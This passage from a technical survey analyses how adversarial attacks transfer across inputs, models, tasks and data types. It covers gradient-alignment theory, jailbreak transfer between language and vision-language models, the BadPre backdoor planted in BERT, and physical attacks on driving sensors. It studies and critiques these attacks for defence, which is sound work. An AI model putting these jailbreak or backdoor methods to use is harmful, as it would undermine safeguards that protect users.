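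The six-dimension scheme counts both transfer to new views of one object and transfer to new objects as cross-instance transfer, but transfer to new views is easier to achieve. A patch on a particular stop sign only has to work on new views of that sign. The distinction also affects what counts as a separate test case when calculating a success rate. If a patch fools a detector in 900 of 1,000 video frames of one car, the rate is 90%, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the test covers only one car.

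### Current vision-language models

Universal perturbations still work on models that combine images with text. *LAMP* (2026), which attacks models that take several images at once, succeeded 70.23% of the time against one defence and 69.21% against another. A 2025 method succeeded 56.33% of the time against the first defence.

Such figures should be compared with the error rate from guessing. One of the questions shown in *LAMP* has three possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get it wrong two times in three. If any wrong answer counts as success, a rate near 70% could mean that the attack has confused the model without controlling it. *VisInject* (2026) uses 6,615 pairs of responses to measure separately whether an altered image disrupts the answer and whether it injects the attacker's content. It concludes that disruption and injection are different effects, which matches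 the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks on classifiers.

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs a fixed image pattern with a fixed replacement word and aims for the attack to transfer across models, datasets and tasks at once. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that no earlier work had evaluated universal attacks on driving systems built on vision-language models, even though an attacker who puts a patch on a road sign can't know which model a passing car will use.

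### Is this transfer or ordinary generalisation?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues define a cross-instance attack as one that is "initially crafted for a specific instance" and then works on others in the same dataset. Few of the attacks in this section fit that definition, because most were not made for a single input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues optimised their perturbation on 10,000 images from the start, Wallace and colleagues used batches of text, and Mopuri and colleagues' first method used no images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did test one case that fits, as a comparison. They added a perturbation made for one image to other images, and it fooled the model on far fewer of them than the universal perturbation did.

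There is a good case for calling the rest generalisation. The attacker fits v to a sample and tests it on fresh examples from the same population, just as a developer trains and tests a classifier. The attack is meant to work on new images, so success on them does not take it beyond its intended target. The attacker can also estimate the success rate reliably in advance from a held-out sample. Someone attacking an unknown model has no comparable estimate, because success on the surrogate is a poor guide to success on the target.

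An attack optimised over many sources normally still counts as transfer. Liu and colleagues called it transfer when they made images using four networks and tested them on a fifth, and the only difference here is that the sources are images rather than networks. There is also no obvious number of images at which to draw a line. Park and colleagues repeated their training experiment with perturbations optimised over 1 to 256 images. The accuracy of the new networks fell from 74.5% for one image to 61.3% for four, 34.3% for sixteen and 19.1% for 256, which looks more like a gradual change than two separate phenomena.

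The argument from prediction seems stronger. If the new inputs come from the same population as the sample, "generalisation" is the more accurate word, and it makes clear that the result should be checked on held-out data. "Transfer" is better kept for inputs that differ systematically, such as when a patch is optimised on daytime images and then seen at night. This usage would exclude most universal perturbations from the cross-instance category as Wang, Zhou and colleagues word it. A small change to the definition would keep them in: an attack is cross-instance if it works on inputs that the attacker did not use to make it. That wording also covers data-free methods, which have no source instance.

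## What happens when the model or its training data changes?

The six-dimension scheme has separate dimensions for a change of model (cross-model) and a change of training data (cross-domain), but the two usually occur together because training on new data produces a new model. One short calculation explains much of what happens in both cases.

### Gradient size and alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, estimated how much of an attack's damage carries over from the surrogate to the target. They measure damage by the target's loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. Let ℓ(x) be the target's loss on the input x, and let g be its gradient there. For a small perturbation δ,

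ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g,

where δ · g means multiplying the change in each pixel by that pixel's number in the gradient and adding up the products. This treats the loss as an even slope near x. It is a good approximation for small perturbations, and for larger ones if the loss curves only a little.

The attacker cannot see g but can compute the surrogate's gradient, ĝ. Suppose that the perturbation can have a length of at most ε, measured as straight-line distance. The surrogate's loss then rises most if the attacker moves the full distance in the direction of ĝ, so δ = εĝ/|ĝ|, where |ĝ| is the length of ĝ. Substituting this into the first formula gives

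increase in the target's loss ≈ ε(ĝ · g)/|ĝ| = ε × S × R,

with S = |g| and R = (ĝ · g)/(|ĝ||g|).

S is the size of the target's gradient. R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the attack would improve the target's answer. A white-box attacker can use g itself, which makes R equal to 1 and the increase equal to εS. R is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that transfers. Only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters, because its length cancels out. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker uses only the sign of each number in ĝ, and the measure of alignment changes slightly.

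Suppose an image has two pixels, the target has gradient g = (3, 4), and the perturbation limit is ε = 0.1. The length of g is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a white-box attacker can raise the loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Surrogate A has gradient (2, 0), so an attacker using it changes only the first pixel. The perturbation is (0.1, 0), which raises the target's loss by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the alignment is 0.6. Surrogate B has gradient (0, 1), which gives a perturbation of (0, 0.1), a rise of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.8. If the target's gradient were (0.3, 0.4) instead, surrogate A's alignment would still be 0.6, but its attack would raise the loss by only 0.03, because this target is ten times less sensitive.

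The formula also allows transfer to be stronger in one direction than the other, because R is the same in both directions but S depends only on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues found that attacks made on their ordinary MNIST network did less damage to the hardened one than attacks made on the hardened network did to the ordinary one. The formula would explain this if hardening made the network's gradients smaller.

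### Surrogates with an unstable loss

The formula describes a single step, but most attacks take many, each following the surrogate's gradient at a new position. If the surrogate's loss is bumpy, the attack may climb a small peak that exists only because of the particular images in the surrogate's training set. The target, trained on other images, may have no peak there.

Demontis and colleagues therefore add a measure of the surrogate's variability, V. They train the surrogate on several different samples from the same source and record the loss of each version, ℓ̂, at the same point. V is the variance of these losses:

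V = mean of ℓ̂² − (mean of ℓ̂)².

If two versions of a surrogate have losses of 0.1 and 0.9 at one point, V is 0.16. If the losses are 0.4 and 0.6, V is 0.01, and the attacker has more reason to expect a similar loss on the target. V is not derived from the formula for damage, and it overlaps with R because a surrogate whose loss changes with every new sample is unlikely to have gradients that match another model's.

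### Tests on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested the three measures on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The targets learned from 5,900 images and the surrogates from 5,900 different ones, and the attacker sent no queries to the target. The team trained a complex and a simple model with each of six learning techniques. The simple models had stronger regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a model's outputs smooth. All twelve models misclassified 1% to 3% of unaltered digits.

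Regularisation made the targets harder to attack. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a maximum distance of 1, a white-box attack raised the error rate to 96% for the complex linear support vector machine but only 19% for the simple one. For logistic regression, the rates were 89% for the complex version and 60% for the simple one. The simple versions had smaller gradients, as the account predicts. However, gradient size (S) is comparable only between models that use the same technique. Complex logistic regression, for example, had the largest gradients of all the models but was not the most vulnerable.

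Regularisation also made the surrogates more useful to the attacker. At a distance of 2, attacks made on the simple linear support vector machine produced an average error rate of 69% across the twelve targets, compared with 22% for attacks made on the complex one. For neural networks, the averages were 66% and 56%. Attacks made on a simple support vector machine trained on a fifth of the surrogate images still produced an average error rate of 64%. These results may help explain why logistic regression, another smooth model, was such a good source of attacks in Papernot and colleagues' experiments.

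Changing only the training images can be enough to stop an attack from transferring. When one complex linear support vector machine was the surrogate for another with the same settings but different training images, their alignment was only 0.14. At a distance of 1, the attack produced an error rate of 9%, compared with 96% for the white-box attack. The alignment between two simple versions was 0.88.

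Over all pairs of models, alignment had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of black-box to white-box error. In a second test, on classifiers that detect malicious Android apps, the correlation was 0.69. In that test, the attacker could add features to an app but not remove any, so that the malware would keep working. An attacker cannot compute alignment without the target's gradient, so it is more useful to people testing their own models, who can compute it without running an attack.

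Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, do not fit the account. Like a single tree, a forest has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the formula predicts no damage. Yet forests were the easiest digit classifiers to attack. At a distance of 1, their error rates were between 43% and 54% whichever surrogate the attacker used, which is about as bad as guessing between two classes. No other target's error rate exceeded 28%. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was above 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests were much more robust in the malware test, where the attacker changed only a few features and so was unlikely to affect all the trees.

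The formula carries over to data poisoning if ℓ stands for the loss on clean test data after the target has trained on the poisoned set, but the advice about surrogates changes. In the poisoning tests in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, the best surrogate usually matched the target's complexity, and a low V mattered less than good alignment. For some support vector machines, a higher V even helped. Some poisoned samples made on a surrogate did more damage to the target than those made on the target itself. This is impossible under the formula, since R cannot exceed 1, but real attacks can get stuck at a poor local maximum in the target's loss that a smoother surrogate doesn't have.

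### Why several surrogates work better than one

In the two-pixel example, surrogate A's gradient points too far to one side of the target's, and surrogate B's points too far to the other. An attacker who weights the two directions equally changes both pixels by the same amount. The perturbation is about (0.071, 0.071), the target's loss rises by 0.495, and the alignment is 0.99, which is better than either surrogate achieves alone.

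This works because the errors partly cancel. Suppose that every model's gradient consists of a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 1 that is peculiar to that model, with all the peculiar parts at right angles to the shared part and to each other. If the attacker averages k surrogates, their combined peculiar part shrinks to a length of 1/√k, and the alignment with a new target is

R = 1/√(2(1 + 1/k)).

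One surrogate gives an alignment of 0.50, and four give 0.63. Adding more cannot raise it above 0.71, because the target also has a part of its own that the surrogates lack. Averaging surrogates also makes the attack less likely to climb a peak that only one of them has.

This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks, which transferred far better from four surrogates than from one. But the errors cancel only if they differ. Suppose that surrogate B's gradient were (4, −3), which is at right angles to the target's and deviates from it to the same side as surrogate A's. Averaging the two directions would give an alignment of 0.32, about half that of surrogate A alone. Several surrogates that share a bias can therefore be worse than one good surrogate.

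### Three meanings of "domain"

Wang, Zhou and colleagues' definition of a domain leaves room for three quite different changes.

The smallest change to the training data is a new sample of the same classes. Demontis and colleagues trained their surrogate and target models to distinguish 8s from 9s, but on different images. Transfer between such models counts as cross-domain only if the two samples come from different datasets, no matter how similar the images look.

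The surrogate may instead have learned a different set of classes from the target. Naseer and colleagues (2019) created this situation in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* by splitting ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and training networks on each from scratch. An untargeted attack is still possible, but a targeted one is harder to set up because the surrogate may lack the label that the attacker wants the target to give.

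The largest change is a new field of application, as when an attack made on a model that analyzes chest X-rays is used against one that labels photographs. The images, classes and purpose all differ. Naseer and colleagues also tested this, and their paper shows how easily the meanings are confused.

### Attacks learned from paintings, comics and X-rays

Naseer and colleagues trained a generator, a network that takes an image and returns a slightly altered version. During training, a fixed classifier scores each image before and after the alteration, and the generator learns to maximize the gap between the two scores. Using this gap was the paper's main technical idea; earlier generators used only the altered image's score. In one comparison, the new objective raised the fooling rate on the network VGG-16 from 79.21% to 86.95%.

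In this design, the pictures used to train the generator and the training data of the surrogate, a fixed classifier, can each come from another field. The abstract's headline success rate of about 99% comes from tests that changed only the pictures. With VGG-16, an ImageNet network, as the surrogate, a generator trained on about 80,000 paintings changed the labels that VGG-19, a similar network, gave to 98.97% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A generator trained on ImageNet photographs reached 99.44%. On ResNet-152, which has a different architecture, the rates were 47.90% for paintings, 52.64% for ImageNet and 58.18% for comics. The source of the pictures made much less difference than the target's architecture. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that universal perturbations work almost as well when the attacker builds them on unrelated photographs.

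Paintings were the best training data for attacking hardened networks. The generator trained on paintings fooled three hardened networks on 64.8% to 74.6% of images, compared with 36.4% to 60.5% for the generator trained on ImageNet. Both attacks used the ImageNet network Inception-v3 as the surrogate and changed each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255.

Attacks across fields of application were much less successful. For this test, the surrogate was ChexNet, a network trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs whose label changed when each colour value could shift by at most 10 steps. The last row is for random noise under the same limit.

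| Pictures used to train the generator | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| Comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| None (random noise) | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |

The noise row matters because this fooling rate counts every changed label, including changes that any disturbance would cause. When both the surrogate and the pictures came from medicine, the attack changed ResNet-50's label on 22.00% of photographs, only four percentage points more than noise did. The success rates of about 88% and 72% in the paper's conclusion match the results for a limit of 32 steps. At that limit, noise alone changed 61.07% of VGG-19's labels and 47.21% of ResNet-50's. The attack transfers from X-rays to photographs, but the effect is much smaller than the abstract suggests.

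ChexNet has the same architecture as DenseNet-121, yet DenseNet-121 was the hardest of the three targets to fool in every row. VGG-19 was the easiest in every row, including the noise row. In this test, the target's own sensitivity seems to have mattered more than how similar its architecture was to the surrogate's.

### Jailbreaks on language models

Researchers who study language models rarely separate a change of model from a change of training data. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines jailbreak transfer as success on new models, "even those with different architectures or training data". In its example, a jailbreak made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also elicited unsafe answers from a model less than a five-hundredth of the size.

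*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) brought wide attention to the subject. Zou and colleagues computed meaningless-looking suffixes on open models and claimed "a notable degree of transfer" to models whose parameters they could not see, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed how general such attacks are in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024).

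Later work has studied when jailbreaks transfer. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 known jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from three families and sampled ten answers to each. Another language model scored every answer for how harmful and how useful it was. They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score over the ten answers and its success as its highest score.

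The researchers gave two models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and compared their internal representations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Two models count as similar if they place the same prompts close together. A jailbreak was more likely to work on the target model if it was strong against the source model and the two models were similar. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

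The measure behind this result is the probability that a jailbreak that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed. Unlike a transfer rate, it shows how well results on the source predict results on the target, so it could be high even for a target that resists nearly all the prompts. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which hides any asymmetry.

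They then tested whether similarity causes transfer. In three pairs of models, they trained the source to imitate only the target's answers to harmless questions. The models' internal representations became more alike, and jailbreaks that were strong on the source worked better on the target. This is good evidence that similarity causes transfer, but imitation training can change more than the representations, and the improvement in transfer did not closely follow the rise in similarity during training.

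The result is close to gradient alignment, since both imply that an attack should carry over when two models respond to inputs in similar ways. The main difference is that Angell and colleagues' measure needs only harmless prompts and no gradients. But it requires access to both models' internal representations, so an attacker cannot apply it directly to a commercial service.

Measured transfer rates for jailbreaks also depend on the judge used to score success. Angell and colleagues found that weak judges often counted an answer as a successful jailbreak just because the model had not refused, even when the answer was harmless. Studies that use such judges will overstate how often jailbreaks transfer.

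### Image jailbreaks on vision-language models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models and found almost no transfer. Images had seemed likely to offer an easier way to attack models, since researchers had already used them to jailbreak vision-language models whose parameters they could see.

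Every image succeeded on the model it was made for, and it worked with many different harmful requests. In the six-dimension scheme, the attacks had cross-instance transfer but not cross-model transfer. They failed to transfer between models even when the source and target shared a vision network or a language model, regardless of whether the language model had undergone safety training.

Using several surrogates did not improve transfer at first. Schaeffer and colleagues made three images, each on a different group of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Finding an image that worked on eight models took about as many steps as finding one for a single model. This suggests that so many images can jailbreak a given model that an attacker can find one that works on all eight surrogates without exploiting a weakness that a ninth model shares.

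Attack images transferred only between models that were nearly copies of each other. Four models had started from identical components, and three of them had then trained on all of the fourth's data plus some extra. An image made on the fourth model raised the other three's scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the fourth model itself. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes. An image made on eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well on the target as on those eight models. The exception was a target whose developers had split its training into two stages, which no image affected.

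These results are compatible with the account based on similarity, but transfer here requires models to be far more similar than it does for image classifiers or text jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues had no mathematical definition of "highly similar", and they stress that failing to find transferable images does not prove that none exist.

Two later papers suggest different reasons for the failure. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes it to the attack method, arguing that the usual objective gives the surrogate a spiky loss, so the image overfits to that one model. This is much the same problem as a high V. The paper proposes a smoother objective and claims that the resulting images do transfer.

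*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests that transfer depends on where the attack acts. In image classifiers, perturbations to the image transferred between models, while perturbations to a network's internal representations transferred little or not at all. A vision-language model converts an image into internal representations before its language component uses it. If image jailbreaks act mainly at that stage, they would depend on how a particular model encodes images. A smoother objective should then help only between models with similar encodings, so testing the 2026 method on unrelated models would help show which explanation is right.

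## Can an attack carry over to another task or another kind of data?

An attack that transfers to a new task usually transfers to a new model too, so similarity between the models still matters. But the source and target models now produce different kinds of output, so the usual way of counting successes no longer applies. For example, an attacker whose surrogate only labels images may want to stop a detector from finding a car or a text-recognition model from reading a word.

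### What counts as success?

A classifier gives one label per image, so each altered image either fools it or doesn't. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. It can miss an object, mislabel it, put the box in the wrong place or report an object that isn't there. It is unclear whether an attack that hides one car out of ten has fooled the detector.

Researchers therefore tend to report how far the target's score falls. The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. It rises when the detector finds more objects and falls when the detector raises false alarms. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For example, suppose a dog covers 100 pixels and the model labels 80 pixels as dog, 60 of them correctly. The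 two regions share 60 pixels and together cover 120, so the score for the dog is 60/120, or 50%.

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* accepts either a success rate or a drop in performance as a measure of transfer, but the two are not interchangeable. Some papers divide the drop by the original score and call the result an attack success rate. If a detector's mAP drops from 24 to 18, this rate is 25%, but it does not show whether the attack ruined detection completely on a few images or worsened it slightly on all of them.

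### Attacking the features instead of the answer

Most of the attacks described so far try to make the surrogate's answer wrong, which ties them to the surrogate's task. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) instead attacks an earlier stage of the surrogate's processing. The attack is aimed at websites that screen uploaded pictures with several systems at once, such as a text reader and a filter for explicit content, so one altered image has to get past all of them.

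Each layer of a vision network turns the image into a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where certain patterns appear. People have trouble making out objects in a low-contrast photograph, and Lu and colleagues guessed that a low-contrast feature map would similarly make objects harder for a network's later layers to recognize. Their method, dispersion reduction, uses an ordinary image classifier as the surrogate and alters the image in small steps to minimize the spread (standard deviation) of the numbers in one middle layer's feature map. The attacker does not need labels, replies from the target, or knowledge of the target's task.

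A simplified version of their argument shows why this does damage. Suppose that a later part of the network decides whether something is present, such as a wheel, by adding up the n features a₁, …, aₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ. Call the total y. If the attack moves every feature a fraction c of the way towards their average, the new total is

y′ = y − c × n × Cov(w, a),

where Cov(w, a) is the covariance between weights and features. It is positive when large features tend to meet large weights, which is what happens when the network has detected the thing in question. The total therefore falls, whether the network uses it to choose a label, draw a box or read a letter.

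Suppose a network produces the features (4, 1, 1) and chooses between two labels. The first label has weights (2, 0, 0) and scores 8, and the second has weights (0, 1, 1) and scores 2. If the attack halves the spread of the features, they become (3, 1.5, 1.5) and the scores are 6 and 3. If it removes the spread, every feature is 2 and both labels score 4, so the scores no longer distinguish the labels.

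The formula covers only the network whose features the attacker can see. For the attack to transfer, the target's features must lose contrast too. Lu and colleagues assumed that they would, because the early layers of different vision networks detect similar simple patterns. This is learned similarity again, but in an early stage of processing rather than in the final answer. Middle layers were the best to attack, because the size limit on the perturbation restricts how much the first layers can change, and the spread of features in the last layers is already small.

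Lu and colleagues made attacks on three image classifiers, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, and ran them against five object detectors and a smaller set of segmentation models. Their attack, dispersion reduction, left the detectors with an average mAP of 12.8, compared with 16.7 for the best existing attack. The averages for segmentation were 20.0 and 25.9 mIoU. They claim in the introduction that their scores are 52% and 31% lower than those of the best existing attack, but these averages are about 23% lower in both cases. The main comparison also omits the scores on unaltered images, so it ranks the attacks without showing how much each one reduced accuracy.

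Existing attacks on classifiers also transferred to detectors, especially when they ran for longer. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, a standard attack of 20 small steps reduced the mAP of the detector Faster R-CNN to 9.7 on one collection of photographs. The same attack with 100 larger steps reduced it to 4.9, and dispersion reduction reduced it to 2.5. So a good part of dispersion reduction's advantage over the standard attack at its usual settings came from more computation. Dispersion reduction was the strongest attack in 25 of 30 detection tests, and all five exceptions involved the detector YOLOv3.

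The team then tried four Google Cloud Vision services, with 100 images per collection. They treated the services' answers to the unaltered images as correct, so every score would be 100 without an attack. The table shows the scores after attacks made on VGG-16. The two existing attacks refine the standard one, and DIM also resizes the image at random during the attack.

| Attack | Image labels | Objects (mAP) | Explicit content | Words read correctly |
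|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41% | 42.6 | 62% | 15.9% |
| DIM | 39% | 36.5 | 57% | 16.1% |
| Dispersion reduction | 23% | 32.9 | 35% | 4.1% |

The table has no row for random noise, which would also change some answers. In Naseer and colleagues' experiments, random noise under a smaller size limit changed 17% to 24% of the labels given by three ImageNet networks. That is far less than the 77% of image labels that changed here, but there is no comparable figure for the other three services, and reading small text may be especially sensitive to noise.

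Later methods use other things that tasks have in common. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe a method by Zeng and colleagues that maps the parts of an image that models for different tasks focus on and the parts they neglect, then uses both maps to build the perturbation. Wang, Ge and colleagues report that, for detectors, transfer depends closely on information about object boundaries.

### The same network with a different task

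Lu and colleagues changed the model and training data along with the task, so their results do not show how much the task itself matters. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, kept more of the network the same. They used two models with the same image-processing design: CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, and DenseCLIP, an object detector that starts from CLIP's parameters and is trained further on detection. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps.

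Little carried over in either direction. An attack on CLIP reduced its share of correct first-choice matches from 46.24% to 0.1%, but lowered the detector's mAP only from 24.0 to 20.3, a loss of about 15% of its original score. An attack on the detector reduced its mAP to 0.0, but CLIP still got 42.08% of its matches right, a loss of about 9% of its original score. The abstract says that attacks made on detection and segmentation often transfer better than attacks made on CLIP's own task, but in this comparison the attack on the detector transferred less well.

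Liu, Liang and colleagues suggest that the attack on the detector overfits to features that matter only for drawing boxes. They also found that the gradients for the two tasks often pointed in different directions (low gradient alignment). Adding the two objectives together did not help much, because the detection task dominated and CLIP still got 39.1% of its matches right. Their own method uses three quarters of the permitted perturbation on the detector and then the rest on CLIP. It reduced the detector's mAP to 5.1 and CLIP's correct matches to 0.24%. The attack is effective on these two known models, but it computes the perturbation on both, so neither result measures transfer from one to the other.

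*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) seems to show otherwise. It tested six detectors and five models for instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately. Attacks transferred between models with similar architectures whatever the task, but less between models with different architectures. The paper concludes that the backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features, matters more for transfer than the task.

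The two results may be consistent if transfer depends on how similar the tasks are. Outlining an object is similar to drawing a box around it, and models for both tasks must locate the object. Matching a whole photograph with a caption relies much less on position. If similarity does explain the results, "cross-task" covers both a small change that hardly hinders an attack and a large one that nearly stops it, even when the target was developed from the source.

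Some recent models perform several tasks with one set of parameters, so an experimenter can change only the task. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) studies vision-language models of this kind. In its examples, an altered image makes the model treat one object as another, and the same substitution appears in the caption, the object's location, the label for its region and the detected boxes. An object is a convenient choice for a targeted attack across tasks because each of these outputs names or locates it in its own way.

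*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) instead keeps the task fixed and changes the type of prompt. Promptable segmentation models outline whatever the user indicates with a point, a box or words. The attack lowered segmentation scores for all three kinds of prompt and on other models from the same family, and was most harmful with text prompts. This is evidence of transfer across prompts and models, not across tasks, although switching from a click to a phrase may look like a change of task.

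### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

An attacker can reach many tasks more directly through a pretrained encoder. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) planted a backdoor in the language encoder BERT without knowing what later developers would use it for. Earlier backdoors in pretrained language models had required the attacker to choose the downstream task in advance.

BERT learns about language by predicting missing words. Chen and colleagues trained it further on a mixture of normal text and text containing a trigger, and replaced the correct answers for the text containing the trigger with random words. The encoder learned to produce a misleading internal representation whenever the trigger appeared. They then added a small output network for each new task and fine-tuned the result on clean data, as an ordinary developer would. Because that data did not contain the trigger, fine-tuning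 did not train the model to stop responding to it.

The ten tasks included judging film reviews, comparing sentences, answering questions and finding names in text. On normal inputs, most of the resulting models scored within about 1% of models built on a clean BERT. The largest loss was 7.69%, on a small task about whether one sentence follows from another. When the trigger was present, scores were 19% to 100% lower than those of clean models given the same inputs.

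Accuracy on film reviews, which have two possible labels, fell from 92.20% to 51.26%, and accuracy on a task with three labels fell from 83.92% to 33.02%. Both results are about what guessing would give, so the backdoor seems to remove the information that the task needs without steering the model towards a particular answer. That would not be enough for an attacker who wants a spam filter to pass every message. Such an attacker needs the model to choose a particular label, and someone who does not know the future task does not know its labels.

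The headline figure of 100% comes from a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score is a correlation that fell to zero. Random guessing would also score zero, though Chen and colleagues describe the result as worse than random guessing. Part of the drop would have happened without any backdoor, since inserting the trigger also lowered the clean model's score from 54.17 to 32.30. This is presumably because a stray word can make a good sentence ungrammatical.

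The team also tried replacing the correct words with their opposites, but this version failed, lowering scores by less than 5% across eight tasks. The researchers suggest that opposites appear in the same contexts ("the soup was hot", "the soup was cold"), so an encoder that learns from context gives them similar representations. If that is right, a backdoor affects many tasks only when it disrupts the representation they share.

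A later attack, NOTABLE, targets language models that developers adapt by writing prompts. According to Wang, Zhou and colleagues, it links the trigger directly to chosen words, so it doesn't depend on the downstream task or the style of prompt. The same survey classifies BadPre as a cross-task attack but places backdoors in pretrained image encoders under cross-model transfer. All of these attacks spread because developers copy the encoder.

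### Attacks on shared preprocessing

An attacker can also target an earlier step instead of the model, such as the one that shrinks the image. Some scaling methods ignore most of the original pixels. For example, shrinking an image from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 100 × 100 by keeping one pixel from each block of 100 uses only 1% of the original. An attacker who controls those pixels can determine the entire small image, while the large one can look almost unchanged to a person.

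Wang, Zhou and colleagues classify these "camouflage" attacks as cross-task transfer because the false picture reaches every task that comes after the scaler. A classifier will label it, a detector will find its objects, and a captioning model will describe it, each correctly for the picture it received. The attack works regardless of the models' architectures, training data or gradient alignment, as long as the scaling method and output size are similar. A scaler that averaged all the pixels in each block would make the attack much harder.

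The survey describes a similar attack on speech systems by Abdullah and colleagues. Before a recording reaches the model, a speech system cleans up the signal and extracts acoustic features. Systems that transcribe speech and systems that identify the speaker do this in much the same way, even though their models and tasks differ. Abdullah and colleagues attacked these shared steps, aiming to make the first kind of system transcribe the wrong words and the second name the wrong person, while keeping the speech understandable to human listeners.

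Whether this counts as transfer is debatable. If the target uses the same scaler as the attacker's test system, the attack only has to work on the same component again. It is useful for a defender to know that the attack works across tasks, but it does so because of how the system is built rather than what its models have learned.

### From images to video

A video is a sequence of images, so video classifiers are a natural first test of transfer between kinds of data. *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who has only image classifiers and wants to fool a video model that recognises human actions, such as throwing a baseball.

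The attacker alters the frames one by one. Like dispersion reduction, the method works on a middle layer of the surrogate and needs no labels. It changes each frame to minimize the cosine similarity between the layer's features for the altered frame and those for the original.

Wei and colleagues tested this on six video networks (three designs, each in two sizes) with two video datasets, UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. They chose one video per action from those that all the models classified correctly, and let each colour value change by at most 16 steps. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on an average of 62% of UCF-101 videos and 75% of Kinetics-400 videos. An adapted version of dispersion reduction with the same surrogate succeeded on 20% and 41%. The higher averages given for the basic method in the abstract, 65.68% and 77.88%, come from a version that used four image classifiers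 together.

The choice of surrogate mattered more than the number. Attacks made with the other three image classifiers succeeded on average on only 36% to 43% of UCF-101 videos. ResNet-101 probably did better because all six video networks contain a three-dimensional form of ResNet. Against one of these networks, attacks made with ResNet-101 alone succeeded on 61.38% of UCF-101 videos, while attacks made with all four surrogates succeeded on 52.47%.

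Many video networks start from parameters copied from an image network, which would make any transfer between them hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by training their video networks from scratch on Kinetics-400, so the attack seems to exploit similarities that the networks learned separately. They also found that image and video networks computed similar features for 400 videos. As the attack proceeded, the features of both kinds of network moved away from the originals, and the two movements were almost perfectly correlated.

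The change from images to video may not itself be much of an obstacle. In most comparisons, attacks made with the four image classifiers together worked better than attacks made by existing methods with one of the video networks as the surrogate. The clear exception was on Kinetics-400, where the basic method with a single image classifier did worse than attacks made on the network TPN-101. Wei and colleagues suggest that these videos contain more information about motion, which image classifiers cannot capture. If they are right, the attack transfers to the extent that the video model relies on what single frames look like.

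Pixels also mean the same thing in images and video, so the attacker can add a perturbation made for an image directly to a video frame. That would be impossible between images and sound, for example. Wang, Zhou and colleagues include another close pair, raw audio waveforms and spectrograms (pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time). One can compute the spectrogram from the waveform, so moving between these also changes how a system represents a recording, not which sense is involved.

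### One object against two sensors

Self-driving cars often combine a camera with LiDAR. Designers expect the combination to be safer because an attack that fools one sensor should leave the other working. Cao, Wang and colleagues (*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, 2021) tested that assumption by designing objects that a car would fail to detect with either sensor.

Earlier attacks affected only one sensor. Stickers change an object's colours but hardly affect LiDAR. Researchers had used lasers against LiDAR but had not shown that lasers fool camera-based models. Cao and colleagues changed the object's shape, which both sensors register. They started with a digital model of a normal object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated how it would appear to the camera and LiDAR. They then moved points on its surface by up to 2 cm in each direction to lower the confidence of both detection networks.

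To show how this attack differs from the video attack, let S be the shape of the object and C be a network's confidence that it has detected something.

Image to video: choose the perturbation using an image network, then test it on a video network.

Camera and LiDAR: choose S to minimise C_camera(S) + C_LiDAR(S), then test it on the same two networks.

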